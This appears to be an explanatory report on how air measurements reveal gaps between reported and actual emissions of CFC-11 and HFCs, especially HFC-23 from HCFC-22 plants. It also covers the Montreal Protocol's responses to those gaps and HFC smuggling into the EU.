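The global calculation could not show where the increase in emissions came from. In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park used measurements from Gosan and from Hateruma, a Japanese island, to trace much of it to eastern China, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The region emitted about 7 kilotonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. No station was well placed to locate the source of the rest.

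Evidence about the factories had to come from investigations on the ground. In 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that Chinese foam companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11. The Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and acted against illegal production. In 2021, scientists reported that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019 and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level or lower. Western and colleagues count the discovery of the CFC-11 emissions among the network's notable recent results.

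Air measurements worked in this case because the increase was large, two stations were downwind of the main source, and CFC-11 had almost no lawful new production that could explain it. Even so, the first public report came about six years after the increase began. A similar rise in an HFC would be harder to recognize as a breach, because countries are still allowed to produce large quantities of HFCs.

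### How the UK corrected its inventory

Measurements can also reveal that a country has overestimated its emissions. The UK's bottom-up inventory estimates HFC emissions from assumptions about how much gas equipment contains, how fast it leaks and how long it lasts. Researchers found in 2016 that its figures for HFC-134a did not match the air measurements, and a larger comparison in 2021 found the problem across several gases. De Longueville and colleagues describe the size of the errors in the UK's 2020 inventory:

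- **HFC-134a:** the inventory was 54 per cent higher than the air-based estimate for 2009–2018.
- **HFC-125:** the air-based estimate was on average 35 per cent below the inventory for 2012–2017.
- **HFC-32:** the air-based estimate for 2018 was about half the inventory figure.
- **All HFCs:** the air-based estimate averaged 73 per cent of the inventory for 2008–2018.

The UK then replaced its model of refrigerant emissions with one that better represents how often equipment needs refilling and how quickly new products spread through the market. Its revised figures are much lower. For HFC-134a, the inventory now gives 4.2 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent for 2016 and 2.7 million for 2023, close to the air-based estimates of 4.1 and 2.7 million. For HFC-32, the air-based estimates are still about 25 per cent lower than the inventory figures.

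The UK's old figures were probably too high by mistake, since the country had no obvious motive to exaggerate its emissions. A gap between reports and measurements therefore doesn't prove concealment. The close match since the revision is weaker evidence of the inventory's accuracy than it first appears, because the compilers knew the results of the air measurements.

### Do national inventories match the air now?

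The most detailed recent comparison covers the UK, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. De Longueville and colleagues combined measurements from 11 stations with two wind models and three statistical methods. They compared the results with the greenhouse gas inventories the countries submitted to the UN climate convention in 2025.

The air-based figures below are three-year averages, centred on the year shown, from the wind model that covers the whole period. All figures are in million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

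| Gas and area | Air, 2016 | Inventories, 2016 | Air, 2023 | Inventories, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a, seven countries | 14.1 | 18.4 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| HFC-125, seven countries | 10.9 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| HFC-143a, seven countries | 11.0 | 10.9 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| HFC-32, seven countries | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| All HFCs, seven countries | 39.7 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 25.7 |
| All HFCs, UK only | 11.0 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

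Inventories and air measurements both show that emissions fell after the EU tightened its rules. The fall was 19.5 million tonnes (43 per cent) according to the inventories, but only 10.9 million tonnes (27 per cent) according to the air measurements. The inventories were probably too high in 2016, mostly because of HFC-134a in France and Germany, and they may now be too low.

HFC-143a, a refrigerant used in supermarkets, accounts for over half of the difference in 2023. France's inventory figure for this gas is less than half the air-based estimate. The second wind model gives 4.5 million tonnes for the seven countries' HFC-143a emissions, also well above the inventories. For HFC-125 it gives 8.0 million tonnes, almost the same as the inventories, so the apparent shortfall for that gas could be due to the choice of model alone.

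Station coverage affects these results even in Europe. The number of stations in the study grew from 5 in 2013 to 11 in 2024. When the researchers left out four of the newer stations, the areas of high emissions around Naples and Vienna became less distinct. Some apparent local increases, such as one near Lyon, may reflect the finer detail that more stations provide rather than a real rise in emissions.

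The seven countries produce only about 2.5 per cent of the world's HFC emissions, which De Longueville and colleagues put at 1,154 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2023. The Ozone Secretariat's figure for 2020 was 1,450 million, but the two figures use different GWP values. Using the treaty's values would raise the 2023 figure to about 1,250 million. The remaining difference probably comes from the methods rather than a fall in emissions, since global emissions of most HFCs are still rising.

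Reports to the climate convention covered only 31 per cent of the global HFC emissions that scientists estimated from air measurements for 2019, or 37 per cent excluding HFC-23, according to *Global and European HFC reported emissions*, an industry summary of the 2022 ozone assessment. Regional studies had found no under-reporting of total HFC emissions in Europe, the United States or Australia, according to the same summary. Much of the global gap exists because developing countries did not have to submit detailed HFC inventories every year.

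Excluding HFC-23, China and India accounted for only about a third of the 2019 gap. The rest came from other countries, many of which have no monitoring station nearby. The next *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* could update these shares, and NOAA's page for the assessment lists its release for the end of 2026.

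## How much more HFC-23 is emitted than reported, and why?

The world emitted about 14.2 kilotonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, roughly seven times the amount that countries' reports account for. The difference is equivalent to 170 to 190 million tonnes of CO2 a year, more than half of the HFC consumption that all developed countries reported for 2024. Scientists have traced about 40 per cent of the difference to eastern China, but nobody has established the cause. The most likely explanation is that factories making HCFC-22 destroy less HFC-23, or create more of it, than their governments report.

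### How the gas forms and how factories destroy it

Chemical companies make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride. Each reaction replaces one chlorine atom with a fluorine atom, and the third goes one step too far:

CHCl₃ + HF → CHCl₂F + HCl (chloroform becomes HCFC-21)

CHCl₂F + HF → CHClF₂ + HCl (HCFC-21 becomes HCFC-22)

CHClF₂ + HF → CHF₃ + HCl (HCFC-22 becomes HFC-23)

Some HCFC-22 always reacts again before it leaves the reactor, forming HFC-23 as a by-product (Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, 2026). The HFC-23 typically amounts to 1 to 3 per cent of HCFC-22 output by mass and can reach 4 per cent. Careful operation can lower this rate, but not to zero.

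Factories can separate HFC-23 from HCFC-22 by distillation and pipe it to an incinerator. Indian producers say they burn it at 1,100°C for at least two seconds. A Dutch plant in Dordrecht reports that its incinerator destroys more than 99.99 per cent of the HFC-23 it receives.

With incinerators this effective, most of the risk comes from gas that never reaches them. Take a hypothetical plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and generates HFC-23 at a rate of 2 per cent:

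50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23, or 14.8 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent

About 0.1 tonnes of HFC-23 escape if the incinerator runs all year, but about 49 tonnes, equivalent to some 730,000 tonnes of CO2, escape if it breaks down for 18 days and the plant keeps running and vents the gas. The Dordrecht plant had a milder version of this problem. Until January 2024, it released waste gas during some start-ups and shutdowns because the pressure was too low to feed the gas into the incinerator. The company says equipment it installed in late 2023 has ended these releases.

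### Why reports and measurements agreed until 2014

From 1995 to 2014, world HFC-23 emissions estimated from air measurements differed from those estimated from reports by an average of only 0.7 ± 1.0 kilotonnes a year, according to Montzka and colleagues. Developed countries reported large cuts over this period. Developing countries began to destroy HFC-23 under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let them sell credits for emission cuts to buyers in developed countries. Destruction approached 10 kilotonnes a year in 2010 and 2011, mostly in China.

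A plant could earn credits only after auditors verified how much HFC-23 it had burned. But each tonne earned about 11,700 credits, worth far more than incineration cost, so a plant could profit by generating extra HFC-23 and burning it. In 2011, Lambert Schneider analysed data from the projects and found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

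After the scheme lost its main buyer, estimates of destruction depended mainly on figures from national governments. The earlier agreement between measured and reported emissions is important evidence that the later gap is real, because a constant error in the air measurements large enough to explain the gap would have shown up before 2015.

### The fall in emissions that did not happen

As the gap opened after 2014, a few developing countries reported that the amount of HFC-23 they destroyed or used as raw material had grown by more than 15 kilotonnes a year. If these reports were accurate, world emissions should have dropped steeply.

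Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, compared reported HFC-23 destruction with measurements from the AGAGE network. The reports implied that emissions would fall by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but measured emissions rose to 15.9 ± 0.9 kilotonnes in 2018, the highest on record at the time. The team suggested that the reported reductions had not fully happened, or that factories were making HCFC-22 without reporting it and releasing the HFC-23 by-product.

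Using readings from Gosan, Park and colleagues (2023) estimated in *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* that emissions from eastern China rose from 5.0 ± 0.4 kilotonnes in 2008 to 9.5 ± 1.0 in 2019, although China had reported large reductions from 2015. For 2015–2019, the excess over reported emissions in eastern China was about 24 kilotonnes, or 47 ± 11 per cent of the worldwide difference. After comparing the emissions with data on HCFC-22 production, they judged that known factories were a more likely source than hidden ones.

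Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) extended both kinds of estimate to 2023 in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. They found that world emissions peaked at 17.3 ± 0.8 kilotonnes in 2019 and fell to 14.0 ± 0.9 kilotonnes in 2023, still five times the emissions reported for 2021. Their regional method gives a lower 2019 peak for eastern China than Park and colleagues found, but the results agree within their uncertainties.

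The table sets their estimates for eastern China beside China's own reports. Most of the air-based figures are uncertain by 0.5 to 0.7 kilotonnes.

| Year | Eastern China, from air measurements (kilotonnes) | All of China, as reported (kilotonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.0 | – |
| 2020 | 6.0 | 0.05 |
| 2021 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| 2022 | 4.9 | 0.64 |
| 2023 | 5.6 | 0.90 |

China joined the Kigali Amendment only in 2021, so its very low figure for 2020 may be incomplete. The comparison for 2023 is more reliable. Eastern China alone emitted 4.7 ± 0.7 kilotonnes more that year than the government reported for the whole country.

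### The gap in 2023 and 2024

Montzka and colleagues put the worldwide gap for 2023 at 11.4 to 12.8 kilotonnes. They added developing countries' reports under the ozone treaty to developed countries' climate inventories, which gives expected emissions of about 2.1 kilotonnes, and subtracted this from the air-based total:

14.2 − 2.1 = 12.1 kilotonnes, give or take 0.7

With a GWP of 14,800, the range corresponds to 169 to 189 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

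The gap has not closed since. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel puts world emissions for 2024 at 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, a figure the Scientific Assessment Panel supplied from its forthcoming 2026 assessment. Countries reported only 1,003 tonnes from chemical plants that year, 938 of them from China. Adding every other known source raises the total to 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. The panel cannot explain the remaining 10,000 tonnes or so. The discrepancy was still a concern when governments met in Kigali in November 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

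### How much escapes per tonne of HCFC-22?

HCFC-22 production has grown, so total HFC-23 emissions only partly measure how well factories control the gas. Scientists therefore also divide world HFC-23 emissions by world HCFC-22 production, which was 1,175 kilotonnes in 2023.

| Case | HFC-23 emissions as a share of HCFC-22 production, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Factories release all the HFC-23 they report generating | About 2% |
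| Emissions estimated from air measurements | 1.1% |
| Emissions expected from countries' reports | 0.1–0.3% |
| Multilateral Fund's benchmark for destruction "to the extent practicable" | 0.1% |

The second figure comes from Montzka and colleagues, although dividing their rounded emissions total by their rounded production total gives 1.2 per cent. It includes HFC-23 from sources other than HCFC-22 factories. Subtracting the highest estimate for those sources, about 2.5 kilotonnes, from total emissions would still leave a ratio of about 1 per cent.

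The reported figures are plausible only if nearly all factories come close to the benchmark. If every factory met it exactly, HCFC-22 production would release about 1.2 kilotonnes of HFC-23 a year, slightly more than countries reported for 2023.

### Factories did destroy much of their HFC-23

Countries reported generating 24.4 kilotonnes of HFC-23 in 2023 and keeping about 23 kilotonnes of it out of the air, mostly by destroying it. Even if all measured emissions had come from their plants, a large amount must have been kept out:

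24.4 − 14.2 = 10.2 kilotonnes

The estimate that factories destroyed or used 10.2 kilotonnes is cautious. Some emissions came from other sources, and factories may have generated more gas than they reported, both of which would make the true amount higher. The gap therefore does not mean that the incinerators were idle.

The trend since 2019 also suggests that factories have actually been destroying HFC-23. By 2023, HCFC-22 production had risen by 15 per cent, while HFC-23 emissions were 16 per cent below their 2018–2019 average. Eastern China accounted for about 80 per cent of the fall in world emissions between 2019 and 2023. Factories there may have destroyed more of the gas or adjusted their reactors to generate less of it.

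The Kigali Amendment can explain only part of the fall in emissions. Emissions from eastern China fell most sharply in 2020, before China was required to destroy HFC-23, and they have not fallen further since 2021. Chinese factories may have been preparing for the requirement, but air measurements cannot show why emissions fell.

### Can other sources explain the gap?

HFC-23 also escapes from other chemical processes and from products that contain it. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates these emissions as follows.

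| Source outside the reported plant emissions | Estimated emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Turning HCFC-22 into ingredients for fluoropolymers | 100–1,000 |
| Waste and products leaving HCFC-22 plants | 10–1,000 |
| Electrochemical fluorination, another way of making fluorinated chemicals | 10–100 |
| Fire protection | About 100 |
| Making computer chips and other electronics | About 100 |
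| Very low-temperature refrigeration | 80–100 |
| Other fluorinated chemicals | About 70 |
| Impurities in HCFC-22 leaking from old equipment | About 27 |
| Use of HFC-23 as a raw material | About 26 |
| **Total** | **About 500–2,500** |

The range of the estimate for waste and products is wide because the panel does not know how much of this gas plants already include in their reported emissions, or how much they remove before it can escape. Making HCFC-22 also produces hydrochloric acid, which other industries use to clean metal. If the acid from all HCFC-22 plants contained 0.02 per cent HFC-23 by mass, it would carry away about 700 tonnes of the gas each year, which could then escape far from the plants that made it. This would explain only about 6 per cent of the gap.

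Deliberate uses of HFC-23 are also too small to explain the gap. Countries reported consuming about 2,200 tonnes in 2024, for purposes such as chip-making and fire protection. Even if all of it had escaped that year, it would have equalled less than a fifth of the gap.

A new source would also have had to grow very quickly from 2015, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel found no process or use that did. The committee that led its report includes employees of chemical companies and an official from China's environment ministry. They know the industry well but have an interest in showing that the industry's reports are accurate, which makes their conclusion that known sources cannot explain the gap more convincing.

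Some HFC-23 forms in the atmosphere. HFC-143a and several newer refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetaldehyde, and sunlight turns a small part of this into HFC-23. In 2025, two laboratory teams using different methods both measured a yield of 0.17 per cent. Montzka and colleagues therefore halved their upper limit for this source to 0.22 kilotonnes a year, under 2 per cent of the gap between emitted and reported HFC-23.

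Unreported HCFC-22 factories are harder to rule out. At a generation rate of 2 to 4 per cent, they would have to make 300 to 600 kilotonnes of HCFC-22 a year and release all their HFC-23 to account for the whole gap. That is a quarter to a half of the world production that countries report. An industry of that size would need so much chloroform and so many customers that it could hardly go unnoticed. Smaller amounts of hidden production could still explain part of the gap.

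### How a factory could report too little by mistake

The known HCFC-22 factories remain the most likely main source, because they generate enough HFC-23 to explain the gap between actual and reported emissions, and because reported destruction rose as that gap opened. But their reports could be wrong even if no one falsified them.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel describes a plant that tests its main vent only four times a year. If the HFC-23 is being incinerated during all four tests, the operator could record zero emissions even though the plant vents gas on other days. An operator might also treat readings below an instrument's detection limit as zero, or never test the tanks that hold hydrochloric acid.

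Reported emissions vary widely between countries. China reported an average of about 41 tonnes per plant for 2024 and the United States about 6 tonnes, while India reported zero from its five plants in each year from 2021 to 2023. The panel could not fully explain these differences. A higher figure may reflect a plant's size or design, or more thorough measurement, rather than worse control.

Indian producers, for example, calculate how much HFC-23 they captured by adding the quantity they send for incineration to the change in their stored stock. This calculation would exclude any gas that leaked before reaching the tank or the flow meter. India describes its system as a closed loop, but there are no recent regional air measurements to check whether its emissions are really zero.

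### China's account and its margin for error

China's environment ministry says it has sent experts to every HCFC-22 producer each year since 2021. Technical experts check measurements and incinerators, while financial experts check sales and stocks. The ministry uses their findings for its reports under the treaty. It also requires plants to keep records and to prevent releases when an incinerator shuts down. As the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel summarizes it, China's submission describes these controls but does not explain the high emissions that scientists measure at Gosan.

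Plants can estimate how much HFC-23 they generate by sampling the gas leaving the reactor every day or by calculating how much chloroform they use. A plant's emissions are the HFC-23 it generates minus what it destroys, sells, stores or converts into other chemicals. Some companies avoided daily sampling because the gas contains dangerous hydrofluoric acid. Before a national technical standard took effect in March 2026, visiting experts could choose a method to suit each plant.

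When HFC-23 emissions are calculated by subtracting the amount that did not escape from the amount generated, a small error in either figure can cause a large error in the result. In 2023, China reported generating 19.3 kilotonnes and emitting 0.9, which implies that about 18.4 kilotonnes did not escape. If the plants had generated 5 per cent more than reported and the amount that did not escape were the same, they would have emitted about 1.9 kilotonnes, twice the reported amount.

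Small errors cannot explain the whole discrepancy. To account for the excess in eastern China alone, China would have had to understate the amount of HFC-23 it generated by about 4.7 kilotonnes (24 per cent of the reported figure) or overstate the amount it disposed of by a similar quantity. Errors that large would have to affect many plants in the same direction or a few large plants severely.

If factories worldwide had destroyed as much HFC-23 as countries reported, and underestimated generation were the only cause of the gap, they would have generated about 36.5 kilotonnes in 2023. This is 3.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production, which is chemically possible. But the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates world generation at 16 to 32 kilotonnes, so underestimated generation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some of the reported destruction probably did not happen, unless large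 unknown sources exist.

### Most of the emissions have no known location

Scientists have located 43 per cent of world HFC-23 emissions, most of them in eastern China. The other regions with estimates for 2023 account for only 2 to 4 per cent of the gap between estimated and reported emissions, and some of that may reflect reporting rules rather than missing data.

South Korea, for example, reported under the ozone treaty that its chemical plant emitted no HFC-23 in 2023, while air measurements put the whole country's emissions at 0.23 ± 0.02 kilotonnes. But its climate report for 2022 lists about 0.18 kilotonnes from refrigeration, fire protection and electronics, uses that the ozone treaty's rule on plant emissions does not cover. They could account for most of the apparent gap.

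The rest of the world's emissions are more puzzling. About 8.1 kilotonnes came from places without a regional estimate in 2023. The five countries that generate HFC-23 but have no recent regional estimate, including India and the United States, reported only about 7 per cent of world generation, or 1.7 kilotonnes. Suppose that they had released all of it, and that other industrial sources had emitted their estimated maximum of 2.5 kilotonnes in places without monitoring:

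8.1 − 1.7 − 2.5 = 3.9 kilotonnes

Even on these generous assumptions, almost 4 kilotonnes remain unexplained. Some of this gas may come from parts of China whose emissions Gosan does not detect, and some from plants elsewhere that generate more HFC-23 than they report or from an unidentified source. The evidence does not show how much each contributes.

Nobody has shown that any country falsified its reports. The estimate for eastern China is strong evidence that China's reported total is too low, but it does not show why. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel concludes that only inspections at individual plants can show whether operators measure all their emissions. Its terms of reference bar it from judging the success of national regulations, and it leaves those inspections to the operators and their governments.

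## What have governments done about the HFC-23 gap?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted a decision on HFC-23 at every yearly meeting since 2023. In all four decisions, they asked for more information. Although measured emissions in 2024 were still about 10,000 tonnes higher than known sources could explain, the parties did not use any of these decisions to order an inspection or accuse a country of a breach. One reason is that the duty to destroy HFC-23 includes no numerical limit that a country could exceed.

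### What does "to the extent practicable" require?

The duty to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" has no minimum rate of destruction, and it is unclear whether high cost can make destruction impracticable. If an incinerator broke down for three weeks, one government could argue that destruction was impracticable during that time, and another could reply that the plant should have stored the gas or stopped production.

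The duty applies only to plants that make HCFCs or HFCs. A separate factory that turns HCFC-22 into ingredients for fluoropolymers may therefore fall outside it, even though this process could release up to 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year worldwide.

The reporting rule is more precise. Countries must report all of each plant's emissions, including those from leaking equipment and process vents, not only what leaves the incinerator. These figures exclude gas captured for use, destruction or storage.

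The Multilateral Fund has put a number on the duty to destroy HFC-23. Its grants for plants in Mexico and Argentina allow emissions of at most 0.1 kilograms of HFC-23 per 100 kilograms of HCFC-22 produced. For a plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, the limit is:

50,000 × 0.001 = 50 tonnes of HFC-23

If the plant generates HFC-23 at a rate of 2 per cent, or 1,000 tonnes a year, it has to keep 95 per cent of the gas out of the air. Venting during an 18-day incinerator breakdown would use up almost all of the 50 tonnes it may emit in a year.

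This benchmark is a condition of the grants and does not bind other countries, but it indicates what the parties have considered practicable. China accounts for 68 per cent of world HCFC production, according to NRDC. If it made the same share of the 1,175 kilotonnes of HCFC-22 produced in 2023, it would emit about 0.8 kilotonnes of HFC-23 at the benchmark rate. China reported 0.9 kilotonnes that year, close to the benchmark. The air-based estimate for eastern China alone was 5.6 kilotonnes, seven times the benchmark. Even after subtracting 2.5 kilotonnes, the highest estimate for all other industrial sources worldwide, the remainder is about four times the benchmark.

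### Who could open a case?

A non-compliance case can begin in three ways under the treaty's 1998 procedure:

- **Another party** can submit a complaint with corroborating information.
- **The Secretariat** can ask a country for information if it notices a possible breach while preparing its reports. If the country does not answer within about three months, or the matter remains unresolved, the Secretariat informs the Implementation Committee.
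- **The country itself** can report that it is unable to comply despite its best efforts.

Scientists and the treaty's expert panels can publish an estimate or present it to the parties, but only a government or the Secretariat can open a case based on it.

The procedure does not define corroborating information, so a government could submit the measurements from Gosan, the South Korean station downwind of eastern China. These would support a complaint about under-reporting better than one about failing to destroy HFC-23. To find that China had not destroyed the gas "to the extent practicable", the committee would also need to know which plants released it and whether they could have prevented the release.

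The committee has little power to investigate. It may gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. Its ten members are governments, two from each of five regional groups, according to *Issues for discussion* (2026), a note by the Ozone Secretariat for the Kigali meeting.

The parties could probably open a case about HFC-23 on the existing evidence, but they would need records or measurements from the plants to prove that a country had broken its duty to destroy the gas. Cases about consumption are much easier to prove because a country's own figures can show the breach, as they did for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. A country that reports low HFC-23 emissions provides no such evidence.

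### What the parties asked for from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked the Scientific Assessment Panel and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to report on HFC-23 emissions (Decision XXXV/7). The panels' 2024 reports confirmed a large gap.

Decision XXXVI/3, which the parties adopted in Bangkok in 2024, asked the panels to update their reports and asked countries with HCFC-22 plants to explain how they estimate their HFC-23 emissions. It also covered air monitoring and research into the sources of emissions. According to IISD, the talks were among the most heated of the meeting.

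The panels reported in 2025 that their main conclusions had not changed. Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland then proposed another round of updates. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) records that some delegates asked why the parties should keep requesting the same reports. Others answered that the gap was too large for the uncertainties in the two panels' methods to explain.

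One delegation, unnamed in the bulletin, wanted the panels to give more detail on the discrepancy in "Eastern China" since about 2015. Delegates disagreed strongly over whether a decision should mention a specific region, and removed the reference to Eastern China on the last day. They also deleted a request for adequate funding to help developing countries reduce HFC-23 emissions. Because the parties decide by consensus and have never held a vote, a few determined delegations can keep a phrase out of a decision.

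Delegates also disagreed about how much the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel could usefully say about the methods used under the Clean Development Mechanism, the UN scheme that had paid for HFC-23 destruction. Those methods matter because reported emissions matched measured emissions while the scheme was running.

China's delegates described their work with universities and foreign scientists to find the sources of the emissions and asked what more they could do. They also asked why other countries were not investigating at home, and why the United States was delaying publication of its HFC-23 data. The questions were reasonable, since no one knows where most of the world's HFC-23 emissions come from, but they do not explain the high measurements downwind of China.

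The final text, Decision XXXVII/2, asked both panels for more analysis of the discrepancy, the methods countries use and the best ways to reduce emissions. It invited countries with HCFC-22 plants that had not yet described their methods to do so voluntarily by 28 February 2026. It also invited countries to report how much HFC-23 they generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025, and to encourage research into their own emissions.

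A separate proposal, on the use of controlled gases as raw materials, could have produced more information about the chemical plants. Companies still make HCFC-22 mainly for this use. An early version of the proposal invited countries to provide data on emissions from these processes, but some delegations objected to the extra work and argued that the data should be reported under the UN climate convention. The negotiators deleted the invitation and then could not agree on the rest.

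### What changed in Kigali in 2026?

The parties discussed HFC-23 again in Kigali in November 2026. They encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions data derived from air measurements and any related analysis of how much HFC-23 is generated and released. They also asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for further analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Voluntary sharing could help if governments hold unpublished measurements. It would be particularly useful if China released readings from places the Gosan station does not cover. But better air data would not show whether a plant's operator was measuring all its vents. That would take inspections at individual plants, and the Secretariat mentions no request for them in its account of the decision.

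### Why there was no decision on new monitoring stations

Governments have also discussed filling gaps in the network of stations that measure these gases. In 2025 they asked the Secretariat to continue assessing possible sites and gave it $100,000 for the work. Negotiators spent much of one session discussing how to refer to the "interested Parties" that would take part. They ran out of time on the last evening and deleted the whole preamble to reach agreement.

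By July 2026, the treaty's advisers had identified ten locations for monitoring stations in five priority regions: southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam had expressed interest in hosting stations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A station in southern Asia could provide the first recent check on India's report of zero HFC-23 emissions. The priority regions do not include Mexico, Russia or the United States, which also generate the gas but have no recent regional estimates. Mexico, which said it already had usable infrastructure, asked whether the programme could extend beyond the five regions.

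Money was becoming less of an obstacle. The Multilateral Fund had agreed in June to open a funding window for pilot projects, and the EU was trying to raise €4.5 million for at least three stations. China was building its own large monitoring station and calibration facility.

The harder questions were about control of the monitoring stations. Saudi Arabia and India insisted that hosting one was voluntary and that the stations must not be used for policing or enforcement. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries would have to consent if a station could detect their emissions. Requiring consent could let a country veto measurements taken outside its borders, and the stations would then be least likely to cover the countries with the most to hide.

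The talks in Kigali covered governance, financing, data-sharing and liability. The parties could not agree on operating arrangements for host countries, among other matters, and adopted no decision. Countries that want a monitoring station may still be able to use the pilot funding, but without common terms a host might withhold readings or release them too late to be useful.

The existing network is also vulnerable. IISD reported that delegates at talks in July 2025 worried about US cuts to atmospheric monitoring and about relying on one country for so much of it.

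### What have countries required of their own factories?

China paid HCFC-22 producers subsidies to run their HFC-23 incinerators from 2014 to 2019. Measured emissions from eastern China rose during most of that period, so the payments evidently did not ensure that plants destroyed all the gas.

On 15 September 2021, the day the Kigali Amendment took effect in China, the country's environment ministry banned plants from releasing by-product HFC-23 directly into the air. Companies may use the gas for permitted purposes but must destroy the rest as far as practicable. China's revised regulation on ozone-depleting substances and HFCs, in force since March 2024, gave the ban a stronger legal basis. It also requires companies that generate large amounts of such by-products to install automatic monitoring equipment connected to the authorities' systems.

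The ministry's yearly expert visits provide some enforcement, but the experts may not learn about a release from months earlier unless the plant recorded it. Automatic monitoring could record such releases if the equipment covers every vent and keeps working when the incinerator stops. Its records would do far more to explain the Gosan measurements than another estimate of national totals. None of the four decisions required China to share such records.

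Other producers have similar rules:

- **India** ordered its five HCFC-22 producers to incinerate HFC-23 at their own expense in October 2016, the same week that governments adopted the amendment.
- **The United States** has limited HFC-23 emissions from most production lines since October 2022 to 0.1 per cent of the chemical the line is meant to produce. This is the same ratio as the Multilateral Fund's benchmark, but in the United States it is binding.
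- **The European Union** requires companies that sell fluorinated gases there to show that HFC-23 created during their manufacture was destroyed or recovered. The rule applies to imports as well as European products.

The EU rule is unusual because it gives foreign factories a commercial reason to control HFC-23. But importers usually must rely on the manufacturer's documents, and a plant that measures its emissions badly can still supply convincing paperwork. The rule also has no effect on HCFC-22 that a Chinese company turns into plastics for the Chinese market.

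### Avoidance or patience?

Environmental groups think governments should address the gap directly as a compliance issue. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* argues that the gap raises concerns about compliance with the Kigali Amendment. At the 2026 meeting, 14 civil society organizations called for stronger monitoring, reporting and compliance, including on HFC-23, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

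The argument for patience is based largely on CFC-11, a banned gas whose emissions rose again in the 2010s. The parties never declared China in breach, yet emissions fell soon after scientists reported the increase and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal production. Cooperation did not require a complete account of what had happened. Three years after the discovery, EIA (2021) noted that emissions were falling again but that the exact scale of the illegal releases was still unknown.

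CFC-11 is an imperfect precedent because almost any new production of it was illegal, whereas HFC-23 is a lawful by-product. A plant that vents HFC-23 also leaves no product for an investigator to buy and test. But HFC-23 should be easier to deal with in one respect, because the government already knows the plants involved. China's HFC-23 reports for 2024 imply that there are only about 23 of them, while the Chinese authorities had to find hidden CFC-11 producers.

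Slow progress on HFC-23 is already straining relations between governments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported frustration among delegates in 2025, and fear that trust would suffer without a solution soon. A formal accusation might make China less willing to cooperate, but governments have avoided making one and still have no explanation for the gap.

Governments' decisions since 2023 fit the criticism that they are avoiding the question better than they fit the comparison with CFC-11. The parties have mostly requested more analysis of national reports and air measurements, which does not supply the missing facts. They could ask for plant-level records without accusing anyone. The Secretariat could also ask China for an explanation under the non-compliance procedure without another government filing a complaint.

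## How are HFCs smuggled into Europe, and how much?

Smugglers bring HFCs into the European Union by declaring them as something else, diverting shipments bound for other countries, or hiding cylinders in trucks and buses. Recent estimates put the illegal trade at roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the legal market, but nobody has measured it directly. The EU's official figures show legal sales within the limit every year since 2015, but they cover only the gas that companies report.

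### Why the EU has its own quotas

EU emissions of fluorinated gases, most of which are HFCs, grew by about 70 per cent between 1990 and 2014, according to the European Environment Agency's *Hydrofluorocarbon phase down in Europe*. They grew mainly because HFCs replaced HCFCs and the cooling industry expanded. The EU agreed on its own phase-down in 2014, two years before the Kigali Amendment.

Since 2015, companies have needed quota, measured in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, to put bulk HFCs on the EU market. Since 2017, importers of air conditioners and other equipment already filled with HFCs have also needed authorizations from quota holders. The Kigali limits on consumption don't count the HFCs inside imported equipment.

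In 2024 the EU adopted a new F-gas Regulation that speeds up the phase-down. The total quota drops from about 43 million tonnes to about 22 million in 2027, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026). It falls to 5.2 per cent of the 2015 baseline by 2030 and to zero by 2050. The Kigali Amendment will still allow the EU to consume about 50 million tonnes in 2029 and never requires it to phase out HFCs completely. The two limits cover slightly different things, but the EU's is much stricter.

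### What a smuggler saves

Quota cost an average of €16 per tonne of CO2-equivalent in spring and summer 2025. One kilogram of R-404A counts as 3.922 tonnes:

3.922 × €16 ≈ €62.75 per kilogram

Smugglers do not pay the cost of quota. The table compares that cost with the usual price for companies that service cooling equipment and with the average prices that suspected illegal traders in Italy offered the Environmental Investigation Agency in 2025.

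| Refrigerant | Cost of quota (€ per kg) | Usual price (€ per kg) | Price offered in Italy (€ per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-404A | 62.75 | 80 | 38 |
| R-452A | 34.22 | 80 | 47 |
| HFC-134a | 22.88 | 35 | 28 |
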